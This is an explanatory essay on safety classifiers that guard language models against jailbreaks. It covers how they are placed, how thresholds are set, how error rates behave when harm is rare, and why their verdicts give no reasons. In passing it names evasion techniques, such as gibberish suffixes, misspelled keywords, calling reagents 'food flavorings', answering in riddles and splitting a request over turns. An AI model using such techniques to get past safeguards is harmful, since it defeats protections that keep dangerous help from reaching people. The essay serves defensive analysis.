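# Opaque jailbreak defences and the problem of explaining safety classifiers

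## Jailbreaks and the classifiers that block them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to get help that its safeguards should withhold. A language model is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt. Companies that offer the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. Because this training does not stop every jailbreak, the companies also run safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems, usually smaller than the model they protect, that label a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as allowed or harmful. Most classifiers return a decision without a reason. A user whose request fails learns little more than that it failed, and the developer often gets only a number.

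Attackers vary the wording, form and order of their prompts, either by hand or with software that searches for prompts that work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry most about universal jailbreaks. A novice attempting a complex scientific process needs correct answers to a long series of questions and usually cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use.

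### Why refusal training is not enough

Refusal training has improved quickly. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the attacks, so the remaining 8.5% is not the success rate of a real attacker. A request that a model does not refuse may still not produce a harmful answer. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of attacks and defences, found that some attacks fail because the model lacks the competence to carry out the distorted request.

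Classifiers can block many of the jailbreaks that a model fails to refuse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without classifiers on jailbreak attempts held out of the classifiers' training data. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the system with classifiers refused more than 95%. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) also reports that content filters often blocked existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to evade a filter. Tests on a model without filters may therefore overstate how well jailbreaks work against a deployed product.

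A classifier gives attackers a second defence to get past. In *SoK*, another survey, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak as successful only if the classifier allows the exchange and the model it protects still produces harmful content. How much protection the classifier adds depends on whether it and the model fail on the same prompts. Two defences that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent, and one in ten if they always failed together.

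Keeping the classifier separate also lets a developer replace it without changing the guarded model. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers, and OpenAI describes a similar combination.

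### Where a classifier can sit

A developer can run a classifier before the guarded model starts writing, while it writes, or after it has finished, and can also have one classifier judge the prompt and response together. Such a classifier might have to handle a pharmacy student's question about how research on snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless but close to toxicology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the same drug to illustrate how hard it is to draw the line, because scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of venom that make blood pressure crash.

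An input classifier scores the student's question before the guarded model starts to answer. If it blocks the question, the model never runs, which saves computation. However, the classifier sees only a single sentence and cannot use the model's answer, which has not been written yet.

If the question passes, the guarded model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high. The student might receive two sentences on the history of the drug before the system stops the answer because the third began to describe the toxin, although a fourth might have made the medical purpose obvious.

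Other detectors run during generation and take as input the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, rather than the text. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer midway. In the student's case, such a classifier would check the model's activations while it processes the material on venom and blood pressure.

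A classifier placed after the response scores the completed answer before the student receives it. By then the evidence is much better, since a full account of captopril is recognisable as medical history. However, Wang and colleagues note that this position can add delay, because the check cannot start until the model has finished.

An answer can also look innocent by itself but mean something else when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone and then scores the response together with the prompt, in batches as the model produces it. In the student's case, the classifier still has the question's mention of a licensed drug as input when the answer reaches the toxin. The researchers tested this design by red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat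 a defence to find its weaknesses. The testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for an older system with separate input and output classifiers. That is about half as many per query, although a count of two makes the ratio uncertain. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run. Some defences cover a whole conversation, since an attacker can spread a request over several turns.

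A blocked request can go to a weaker model instead of being refused outright. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. The student would probably still get a decent answer about captopril, but a professional toxicologist with a harder question might not. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

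### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most blocks depend on a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the classifier rates the item as more likely to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the classifier's verdict on an item depends on whether the score is above it. If it is, the system blocks the item or escalates it to a further check. Otherwise, the system lets the item pass.

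A false positive is a harmless item that the system blocks. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. With *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold, the two error rates are:

- false positive rate = P(*s* > *t*, given that the item is harmless)
- false negative rate = P(*s* ≤ *t*, given that the item is harmful)

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the missed-attack rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, so neither depends on how common harmful items are. Some papers report the complements of these rates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, pairs the missed-attack rate with the benign pass rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. Others report recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.

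To illustrate what the threshold does, suppose five harmless items score 0.03, 0.08, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.63, and five harmful items score 0.35, 0.58, 0.77, 0.90 and 0.96.

| Threshold | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the harmless item at 0.63 scores higher than two of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold can only add false positives and remove false negatives, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

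Keeping false positives low enough for practical use can mean missing many harmful items. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that deployment often requires a false positive rate below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier in that study flagged 40.0% of harmful items. When the classifier wrote out its reasoning first, it flagged only 13.8%, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use in judging a classifier unless the threshold is also reported.

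Developers tend to decide how many blocks they will tolerate, then accept the misses that result. In several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each design withstood attack.

For Fable 5, Anthropic widened its "safety margin", the band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, beyond that of any earlier launch. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules that define the classifier's task and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. The company attributes part of this reduction to the classifier distinguishing harmless from ambiguous requests better, so the change involved more than a shifted threshold.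 Anthropic gave no figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, stating only that it still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

All of this assumes that somebody can say which items are harmful, but often the text alone is not enough to tell. A penetration test, in which a specialist breaks into a system with its owner's permission, involves much the same steps as a crime. Anthropic writes that the two differ in who does the work and under what authority. For now, it blocks requests for help with penetration testing on Fable 5. A security professional may call such a block a false positive, even though the classifier correctly applied the developer's rules.

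### When harm is rare

A classifier's error rates are measured separately for harmless and harmful items. Someone reviewing a flag wants to know how likely that flag is to be right, which depends heavily on how rare harm is.

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges, or 500. Even if the classifier catches all 100 harmful exchanges, the other 400 flags, four in every five, are false. If it misses 40 of the harmful exchanges and still raises 500 flags, 440 of them are false.

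The classifier in this example is not a bad one. It blocks 400 of 999,900 harmless exchanges, a false positive rate of about 0.04%, so that an ordinary user would meet a wrongful block about once in 2,500 exchanges. The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is low all the same, because it also depends on the share of exchanges that are harmful:

precision = (recall × share harmful) / (recall × share harmful + false positive rate × share harmless)

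A classifier with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.04% has a precision of about 20% when 0.01% of items are harmful. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the same classifier would flag all the harmful items and, on average, fewer than one harmless item, for a precision above 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many flags a moderator will find to be wrong when harm is rare.

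The flag rate in the example is realistic, but the number of harmful exchanges is made up. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts every flag, right or wrong, so it is not a false positive rate.

Measurements from a related task show how far precision can fall. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to catch attacks that turn agents, models that act through software tools, against their users. One detector ranked a random attack above a random non-attack 87.9% of the time, a respectable result, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are non-attacks that are difficult to tell from attacks. False positives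 can therefore fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as the student with the question about venom.

That student and an attacker may well receive the same notice. The developer can reread and judge each of the 500 exchanges, but the flag shows only that the score was above the threshold. It does not separate the 100 from the 400, and neither the user nor the developer can tell from it what in the exchange produced the verdict.

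## Two meanings of "black box"

Many people would use "black box" to describe a classifier that returns a score but no reason. Researchers who study jailbreak defences also use the phrase for a defence that works without access to the guarded model's internals. A defence can have either property without the other, and access to a model's internals does not provide an explanation.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, use "black box" in the access sense. They assume a defender who sees the incoming prompt and the results of its own analysis, but none of the guarded model's activations. They also describe the attacker's access as black-box, because the attacker can submit prompts and read the replies but cannot inspect the defence. Neither use implies that the defence's verdicts are hard to explain.

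Yin and colleagues' own defence produces more readable text than most classifiers do. A language model turns the prompt into a structured outline, a further step rebuilds the prompt from that outline alone, and the system compares the result with the original. If a jailbreak scatters its request across pieces of code, some of them may be lost in the process, and the system treats the loss as a warning sign. A parallel check judges the original prompt directly. On CodeAttack, a set of jailbreaks disguised as programming tasks, Yin and colleagues report that the defence cut the attack success rate from 15.2% to 0.1%. A developer can compare the two prompts to see what is missing, but not why the language model left it out.

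Access also depends on who runs the defence. OpenAI can run activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 because it has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A company that rents the same model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it must work from the text. Opacity, the lack of a usable account of why a system gave its verdict, can affect both companies equally.

### Where access and explanation come apart

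Wang and colleagues rate 45 guardrails, their word for external defences, on the two properties separately. What they call applicability is whether a defence can protect a model whose internal states are out of reach. Explainability is whether it offers insight into its judgements or a clear rationale for them. Crossing the two gives four kinds of detector:

| | Readable account | No readable account |
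|---|---|---|
| Works without access | Keyword filter | Fine-tuned text classifier |
| Needs access | JBShield, with reservations | Linear probe |

A keyword filter blocks any text that contains a listed word or pattern. It needs only the text, and the match is the whole reason for the block. If "venom" were on the list, the filter would block the pharmacy student's question about captopril, and anyone who saw the match would recognise the mistake. An attacker who knew the list could get past it with a misspelling. Wang and colleagues find rule-based defences transparent and efficient but weak against jailbreaks that do not fit a known pattern.

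A perplexity filter is also readable by design. It uses a language model, which need not be the guarded one, to measure how improbable the text is. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The filter works against attacks that append a string of gibberish found by automated search. The reason for a block is easy to state but has nothing to do with harm, so the filter passes a fluent request for a toxin and might block a harmless prompt full of typing errors.

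A fine-tuned text classifier has no such rule. Its developer takes a language model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples labelled harmful or harmless, until its scores match the labels well enough. OpenAI's moderation classifier is one example, and Wang and colleagues rate it as usable without access but not explainable. A linear probe does need access to the guarded model's activations, because it computes a weighted sum of them. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the numbers in it have no agreed meaning.

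Detectors that need access to the model and also give a readable account are harder to find. Wang and colleagues put GradSafe and Gradient Cuff in this group. Both use gradients, which measure how much a chosen output would change if some number, such as one of the model's weights, changed slightly. GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces on certain safety-critical weights with those of known unsafe prompts, and flags a close match. A developer can describe that procedure in a sentence, but telling the student that her question has gradients similar to those of an unsafe prompt would not help her, or a reviewer, decide whether the block was right.

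JBShield is a better candidate. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) says that it checks the model's activations for two concepts, toxic content and jailbreak manipulation, and detects a jailbreak when both are active. A reviewer could check that account against the prompt. If JBShield flagged the captopril question, the reviewer would find no attempt at manipulation in it. However, researchers chose the names of the concepts, and a direction in a model's activations may also respond to things its name doesn't suggest.

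The explainability ratings need some caution. Wang and colleagues measured how well defences stop attacks, how much delay and memory they add, and how often they flag harmless prompts, but not whether the explanations helped anyone understand a verdict. Their definition of explainability also covers both a rule that an engineer can state and a rationale that a user can follow, so a perplexity filter and a gradient method both count as explainable.

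### Four things that can be hidden

Suppose the student's question about captopril triggers a biology classifier. The service could hide from her that it made a decision, which policy it applied, why it reached this verdict, or how the classifier works internally.

The decision itself stays hidden if the service silently sends her question to a weaker model. If the service visibly refuses, she knows about the decision but may not know whether the policy behind it concerned toxins, medical advice or something else.

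Some guard models do identify the policy. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels a text as unsafe and then assigns it to a category of harm. But the category doesn't explain the verdict. If the student's question about blood pressure medicine were labelled "Biological weapons", the student would know which rule the classifier applied, but not what in the question counted as breaking it.

The reason is whatever in this exchange pushed the score over the threshold, perhaps a phrase about isolating the toxic parts of venom. The mechanism is the general procedure that turns any text into a score. Meta has published Llama Guard's weights, so an engineer can inspect them all and reproduce any verdict exactly, and still not know which part of the student's question mattered. If someone deletes the phrase about venom, runs the classifier again and sees the score drop, they have learned something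 about the reason without knowing anything about the weights.

### Who needs to know what

The student needs to know that the service made a decision, because otherwise she may assume a weaker model's answer is the best available. She also needs to know the policy, so that she can decide whether to rephrase, apply for wider access or look elsewhere. A specific reason would help her contest a mistake, but it would also help an attacker rewrite a prompt. Because the service usually cannot tell her from an attacker, her claim to the reason is weaker, and she has little use for the mechanism.

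The developer wrote the policy and can log every decision, but usually does not know the reason for each one. In the earlier example of 500 flags, of which 400 were false, reviewers who knew what had triggered each flag could sort them faster and would notice if fifty came from the same harmless phrase. The developer also has some need to understand the mechanism, because it cannot predict the next verdict from the reason for the last one. A developer who learns that "venom" caused a false positive still does not know how the classifier will score "toxin", or the same question in French.

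An outside auditor needs different information to check different claims. To check an error rate, the auditor needs the policy, to judge which items are harmful, and either a record of decisions or the ability to submit test items. Counting errors works just as well on an opaque classifier. The auditor needs reasons for the decisions when the developer claims something about how the classifier decides, for instance that it blocks security professionals for what they ask and not for the vocabulary they share with attackers. Other claims would require knowledge of the mechanism, such as a claim that no secret phrase switches the classifier off, which no finite number of test prompts could establish.

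### A detector built from named features

One way to explain each verdict to developers and auditors is to base it on a few properties that people already have words for. Nguyen and colleagues did this for 2-Sigma, a training platform where medical students interview simulated patients played by a language model. Their definition of a jailbreak is much broader than usual, covering any attempt to steer the simulation off task as well as attempts to get unsafe content. For example, the annotators labelled it a jailbreak when one student asked a patient, "Tell me about your family history. Any clowns?"

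The data came from 158 conversations containing 2,302 prompts. Two annotators labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not. Six annotators rated it for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction, on scales of three to five levels, with higher numbers for better conduct. The researchers averaged the six ratings and fine-tuned small language models to predict the averages from the text. They tried seven models and kept the most accurate one for each feature.

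A second layer then predicted from the four scores alone whether the prompt was a jailbreak. The researchers compared seven standard methods for this step. Logistic regression, the easiest of them to write down, has the form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁ × professionalism + *w*₂ × relevance + *w*₃ × ethics + *w*₄ × distraction

Here *p* is the estimated probability of a jailbreak, and training determines *b* and the four weights. A developer can multiply each score by its weight to see which feature contributed most to a flag.

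The researchers kept 11 whole conversations out of training for the final test, so that no conversation appeared on both sides. These held 281 prompts, of which 61 were jailbreaks. The counts below follow from the rates that Nguyen and colleagues report:

| Second layer | Who scored the features | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Models | 50 of 61 | 17 of 220 | 90.0% |
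| Logistic regression | Models | 52 of 61 | 22 of 220 | 89.0% |
| Single decision tree | Models | 44 of 61 | 32 of 220 | 82.6% |
| Fuzzy decision tree | People | 54 of 61 | 9 of 220 | 94.3% |
| Always answers "no" | Nobody | 0 of 61 | 0 of 220 | 78.3% |

The random forest's 90.0% accuracy is less impressive given that a detector that never flagged anything would score 78.3%. It also flagged 7.7% of harmless prompts, which may be tolerable on a teaching platform but is far above the 1% that *Reasoning's Razor* gives as a common limit for deployment.

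The definition of a jailbreak may also have made the task easier. Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak as a decline in professionalism, relevance, ethical behaviour or contextual alignment while the user tries to steer the model. The four features are almost the same as the items in this definition, so it is unsurprising that they predict the label. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen can be professional and entirely relevant, and these results give little reason to expect the features to catch that request.

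### What readability cost

This cannot be determined directly from the study, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their system with an opaque classifier trained on the same prompts and labels. Replacing human ratings with a model's ratings lowered the score from 94.3% to 90.0%, but both systems used the same four named features.

The second layer allows a narrower comparison between readable and opaque models. A random forest is hard to follow because it combines the votes of many decision trees, while logistic regression has five numbers to inspect. Logistic regression classified 250 of the 281 test prompts correctly, and the random forest 253. Logistic regression also tied for the highest accuracy on the training conversations, where the researchers repeatedly held out a fifth of the data. Once the four scores existed, combining them with a readable model therefore reduced accuracy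 very little. The single decision tree did much worse, and the researchers suspect that it fitted the training data too closely.

Reducing a prompt to four scores means the second layer cannot use anything the scores leave out. Yin and colleagues prove a version of this for the outlines in their own defence. If two requests produce the same outline but differ in something that matters, no procedure that uses only the outline can be sure of preserving the difference. Similarly, the clinical detector must classify two prompts with identical scores the same way, even if only one is a jailbreak.

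Several of the detector's misses look like this. "Listen to his forehead" is polite and sounds medical, but it makes no clinical sense, and none of the four features measures that. Other students politely asked the simulation for the answers, which defeats the purpose of the exercise without lowering professionalism or relevance. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding features for clinical actions and for keeping to the workflow. More features would help with such cases, but each needs its own ratings and makes the verdict a little harder to follow.

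Some of the detector's misses were due to questionable labels. Annotators had labelled "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, although a doctor might well ask it. The same labels would have affected an opaque classifier, so a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by using an interpretable detector would require comparing both kinds of system on the same data.

Wang and colleagues' tests also leave it unclear what a defence gives up by being readable. Of the thirteen configurations they compared, the perplexity filter let through the largest share of jailbreaks but flagged the fewest harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded most often, 30.3% of the time, against SmoothLLM, which looks for keywords in the guarded model's answers to several altered copies of a prompt. Both defences follow simple rules, but both also look for very narrow signs of an attack, which alone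 could explain the results. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, had the lowest attack success rate, but it caused long delays and used a lot of memory.

### Whether model-scored features are readable

The four scores in the clinical detector come from four language models with about 400 million parameters in total. A developer can see that a prompt was flagged because it scored low for professionalism. But explaining why the model gave that score is as hard as explaining the output of any other fine-tuned classifier. An ordinary safety classifier could even be described as a detector with one named feature, harmfulness, scored by a model.

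The clinical detector's features are still more useful than a single harmfulness score because they are narrower. A reviewer can read a prompt and judge with some confidence whether it is medically relevant. If the medical relevance score differs from that judgment, the reviewer knows which of the four models to examine.

The more closely the scores follow human ratings, the more we can trust their names. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's predictions account for. It was 0.61 for contextual distraction, about 0.6 for professionalism and medical relevance, and 0.50 for ethical behaviour, so that last score leaves half of the variation unexplained.

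One false positive was an unfinished message, "Jimmy you have any kind". The models gave it low scores, although the student evidently meant to ask an ordinary question. A report that the detector flagged the message for its low scores would correctly describe the second layer. But it would not show that a few missing words had caused those scores, and the student would still have been told something untrue about the message.

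## How a deployed classifier reaches a verdict without a reason

The clinical detector bases its verdicts on four named scores, but Constitutional Classifiers++, the system Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, has no such intermediate scores. Its developers start with rules that anyone can read and end with one number, and each step in between loses something that could have served as a reason.

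### From rules to labels

The developers first write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. This one concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the student who asks how snake venom led to captopril, one rule might permit questions about the history of licensed drugs and another might forbid instructions for concentrating a toxin. At this stage, a person can easily give a reason by pointing to the rule.

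A language model then writes example exchanges under these rules, a method Sharma and colleagues introduced with the first version. An example can illustrate a rule without identifying it, and it also contains features unrelated to the rule. If most of the harmless chemistry examples read like a textbook, a classifier could learn to treat an informal tone as a sign of harm. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that examples closer to real traffic, or aimed at the intended boundary between harmless and harmful, could produce better classifiers.

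Each exchange gets one label, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The label doesn't record which rule the exchange broke or which part of it was harmful.

The label doesn't show where in an exchange the harm is, which is a problem because the system has to score an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. Suppose two answers open with the same sentences about venom and blood pressure. One then describes the history of captopril and the other explains how to extract the toxin, so only the second exchange has the label 1. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards one half, although nothing in the opening is harmful.

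Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this when they trained the linear probe, the part of the system that computes a score from the guarded model's activations. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not flag a whole exchange. They also gave the error at each position *t* a weight:

weight at *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that position, and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a position with a score of −3. Low-scoring positions therefore have little effect on training, so the innocent opening can keep its low score. In tests on stored jailbreaks, the two changes together let through fewer attacks than either one alone. But the weights depend on the probe's own scores, and the high-scoring positions may not be the ones a chemist would identify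 as dangerous.

In these experiments, the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the scores of another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which put the training targets a step further from the rules than the original labels. Training on the original labels worked about as well. A probe trained on another classifier's scores can inherit that classifier's mistakes, and explaining why it learned to score some phrase highly requires investigating a second opaque model.

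### From labels to a score

The researchers built the other main component by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, on labelled exchanges. Fine-tuning rewards the model for matching the labels, whether or not it relies on the right features of the text. A classifier that responds to a writing style common in synthesis instructions could fit the training data as well as one that responds to the instructions themselves.

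Scoring the prompt and the response together makes the classifier harder to evade, but it can also make the reason for a block harder to find. Attackers got past an earlier output classifier by instructing the guarded model to call reagents "food flavorings" or to answer in riddles. An exchange classifier can catch this because the prompt shows how to read the response. But neither text is harmful by itself, so a reviewer could not point to a single phrase as the reason for the block.

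The score changes as the guarded model writes, so the place where an answer breaks off shows roughly when the score crossed the threshold. If the student's answer stopped just after a sentence on isolating venom components, she might reasonably suspect that sentence. However, the score at that point also depends on her question and on everything the model had already written. The deployed probe keeps a running average and stores only one number between tokens, so a developer who wants the earlier scores has to log them separately or run the exchange again.

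### From a score to a verdict

The threshold is set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so a flagged exchange has scored higher than about 999 in 1,000 ordinary ones. Nobody had to decide what probability of harm was unacceptable. If the developer recalibrated on different traffic, the same exchange could get the opposite verdict with the same score.

Running the Haiku classifier on everything would take a lot of compute, so the final system uses a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and the system escalates those above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. Since an escalated exchange can still pass, many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. On the Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the whole system flagged 0.05%. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 exchanges and 500 flags, these rates would send 55,000 exchanges to the second stage, which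 would clear 54,500 of them. The other 945,000 would never get a second-stage score. If one of those turned out to be a successful jailbreak, the record would show only that the probe's score had been too low to escalate it.

The first stage of a safety system can be easier to interpret than Anthropic's probe. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's system for GPT-5, in which a fast classifier checks only whether content relates to biology before a second one that uses more compute examines it. An escalation in that system means the first classifier flagged the content as related to biology, even if the final verdict is harder to interpret. Anthropic's probe targets jailbreak attempts directly, which are harder for a reviewer to confirm.

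For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × Haiku score

Both scores are logits, the same log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) that logistic regression produced in the clinical detector, so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. The following numbers are invented:

| | Probe score | Haiku score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 6.0 (99.8%) | −4.0 (1.8%) | 1.5 (82%) |
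| Exchange B | 1.5 (82%) | 1.5 (82%) | 1.5 (82%) |

The system would treat the two exchanges identically. In exchange A, however, one component puts the probability of harm near 1 and the other puts it near 0, which suggests that at least one of them is badly wrong. A developer who stored only the combined score could not tell this disagreement from mild agreement.

The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 reflect only performance. The researchers tested different mixtures, and nearly equal weights let through the fewest attacks. They chose each mixture using the same attacks they measured it on, so the results probably look slightly better than they should. Still, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helped much more than combining two fine-tuned text classifiers. The two text classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts in a similar order, while the probe's ranking differed more. Cunningham and colleagues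 infer that the probe uses signals the text classifiers don't, but they do not identify them. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Some of its extra signals may therefore relate more to science than to weapons, which would make the student's request more likely to be flagged.

### Why developers build classifiers this way

The first-generation system required 23% extra computation and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, according to Sharma and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite these figures and write that the extra computation and refusals limited where Anthropic could use the system. The later system flagged 0.05% of traffic and cut computation about 40-fold, but these two improvements have different baselines.

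| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% uses the figure published for the original system. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of that system refused 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third from that baseline. The final system refused more than the two intermediate ones, but the researchers measured the systems on traffic from different periods, which may explain differences this small.

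Much of the reduction in compute came from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, which cut the single classifier's compute to about a third before the researchers added a first stage. In the first cascade, that stage was a separate language model about a third the size of the second. Because it processed everything, it used about 77% of the cascade's compute. A probe avoids most of that work because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Using Google's open model Gemma 3 as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

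A classifier that wrote out its reasons would need more computation, since it would have to generate text for every exchange it judged. This is a good argument against writing a reason before every verdict, but a much weaker one against explaining blocks afterwards, because only 500 exchanges in a million would need an explanation. An explanation written afterwards might be plausible without being faithful, however, because the program that wrote it would have to infer what had raised the score.

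The researchers also had little incentive to preserve reasons. They judged the systems by compute use, refusals and the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, which was lowest for the final system. Explaining a verdict would not directly improve any of these measures.

### What other classifiers return

Other families of defence return different things, and some of them are more informative than a single harmfulness score.

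| Defence | What it returns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How improbable the text is | Whether the request is harmful |
| SmoothLLM | A vote over the guarded model's answers to altered prompts | Why the answers differed |
| Llama Guard | Safe or unsafe, with a category if unsafe | What in the exchange fits the category |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | A score for each category of harm | What raised the score |
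| WildGuard | Whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused | What made either text harmful |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One combined score | Which rule and which passage mattered |

Wang and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard set of plainly worded harmful prompts, so none of those requests could trigger it. In their tests on the model Llama 3, the filter let through 62% of prompts even from the attack method that used machine-generated gibberish, and every prompt from the other eight methods.

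SmoothLLM's vote gives some indication of the type of attack. An attack that depends on an exact string of characters tends to fail once some of them change, and SmoothLLM altered 10% of the characters in Wang and colleagues' tests. If the model refused most of the altered copies, a reviewer could suspect such an attack. A jailbreak in fluent prose usually keeps its meaning after a few typing errors, so the vote is much less useful for identifying one.

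Moderation scores are the most detailed of these outputs, but a high score can mean either that harm is likely or that it would be serious. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. The filters it describes block content based on probability alone.

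### Why a category is not a reason

An error code gives only a limited explanation of why a system blocked a request, because a category covers many rules and far more possible texts. Google's guide for developers nonetheless describes the code as explaining the block. Anthropic has published four tiers of use for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as penetration testing, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. Anthropic's programming interface returns the same value, "cyber", for all four, so a programmer whose debugging request fell within the safety margin gets the same code as somebody who asked for ransomware.

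The category may also play no part in the verdict. Llama Guard, for example, generates its category after the decision the category appears to explain. Where a provider runs a separate classifier for each area, the category can be just the name of the classifier that fired. The system could then fill in "bio" without recording anything about the student's question except that its score was too high. With moderation scores, the category does contribute to the verdict, because the system blocks a text when its score for one category crosses that category's threshold. The developer then knows which score caused the block, but not what in the text produced it.

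Narrower categories come closer to being reasons. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer guide to its blocked requests, includes the category "reasoning_extraction" for prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. The guide lists the usual causes, such as an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. A developer who gets this category can search the prompt for such an instruction and remove it. The category "bio" gives the student no comparable starting point, since half her course would match it.

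### What providers tell a blocked user

Wang and colleagues mostly rated published research designs, so their ratings cannot show how much deployed defences explain. Providers' documentation is better evidence. It supports the claim that deployed defences reveal little about the reasons for a verdict, but providers usually disclose that they blocked a request and often name the policy area.

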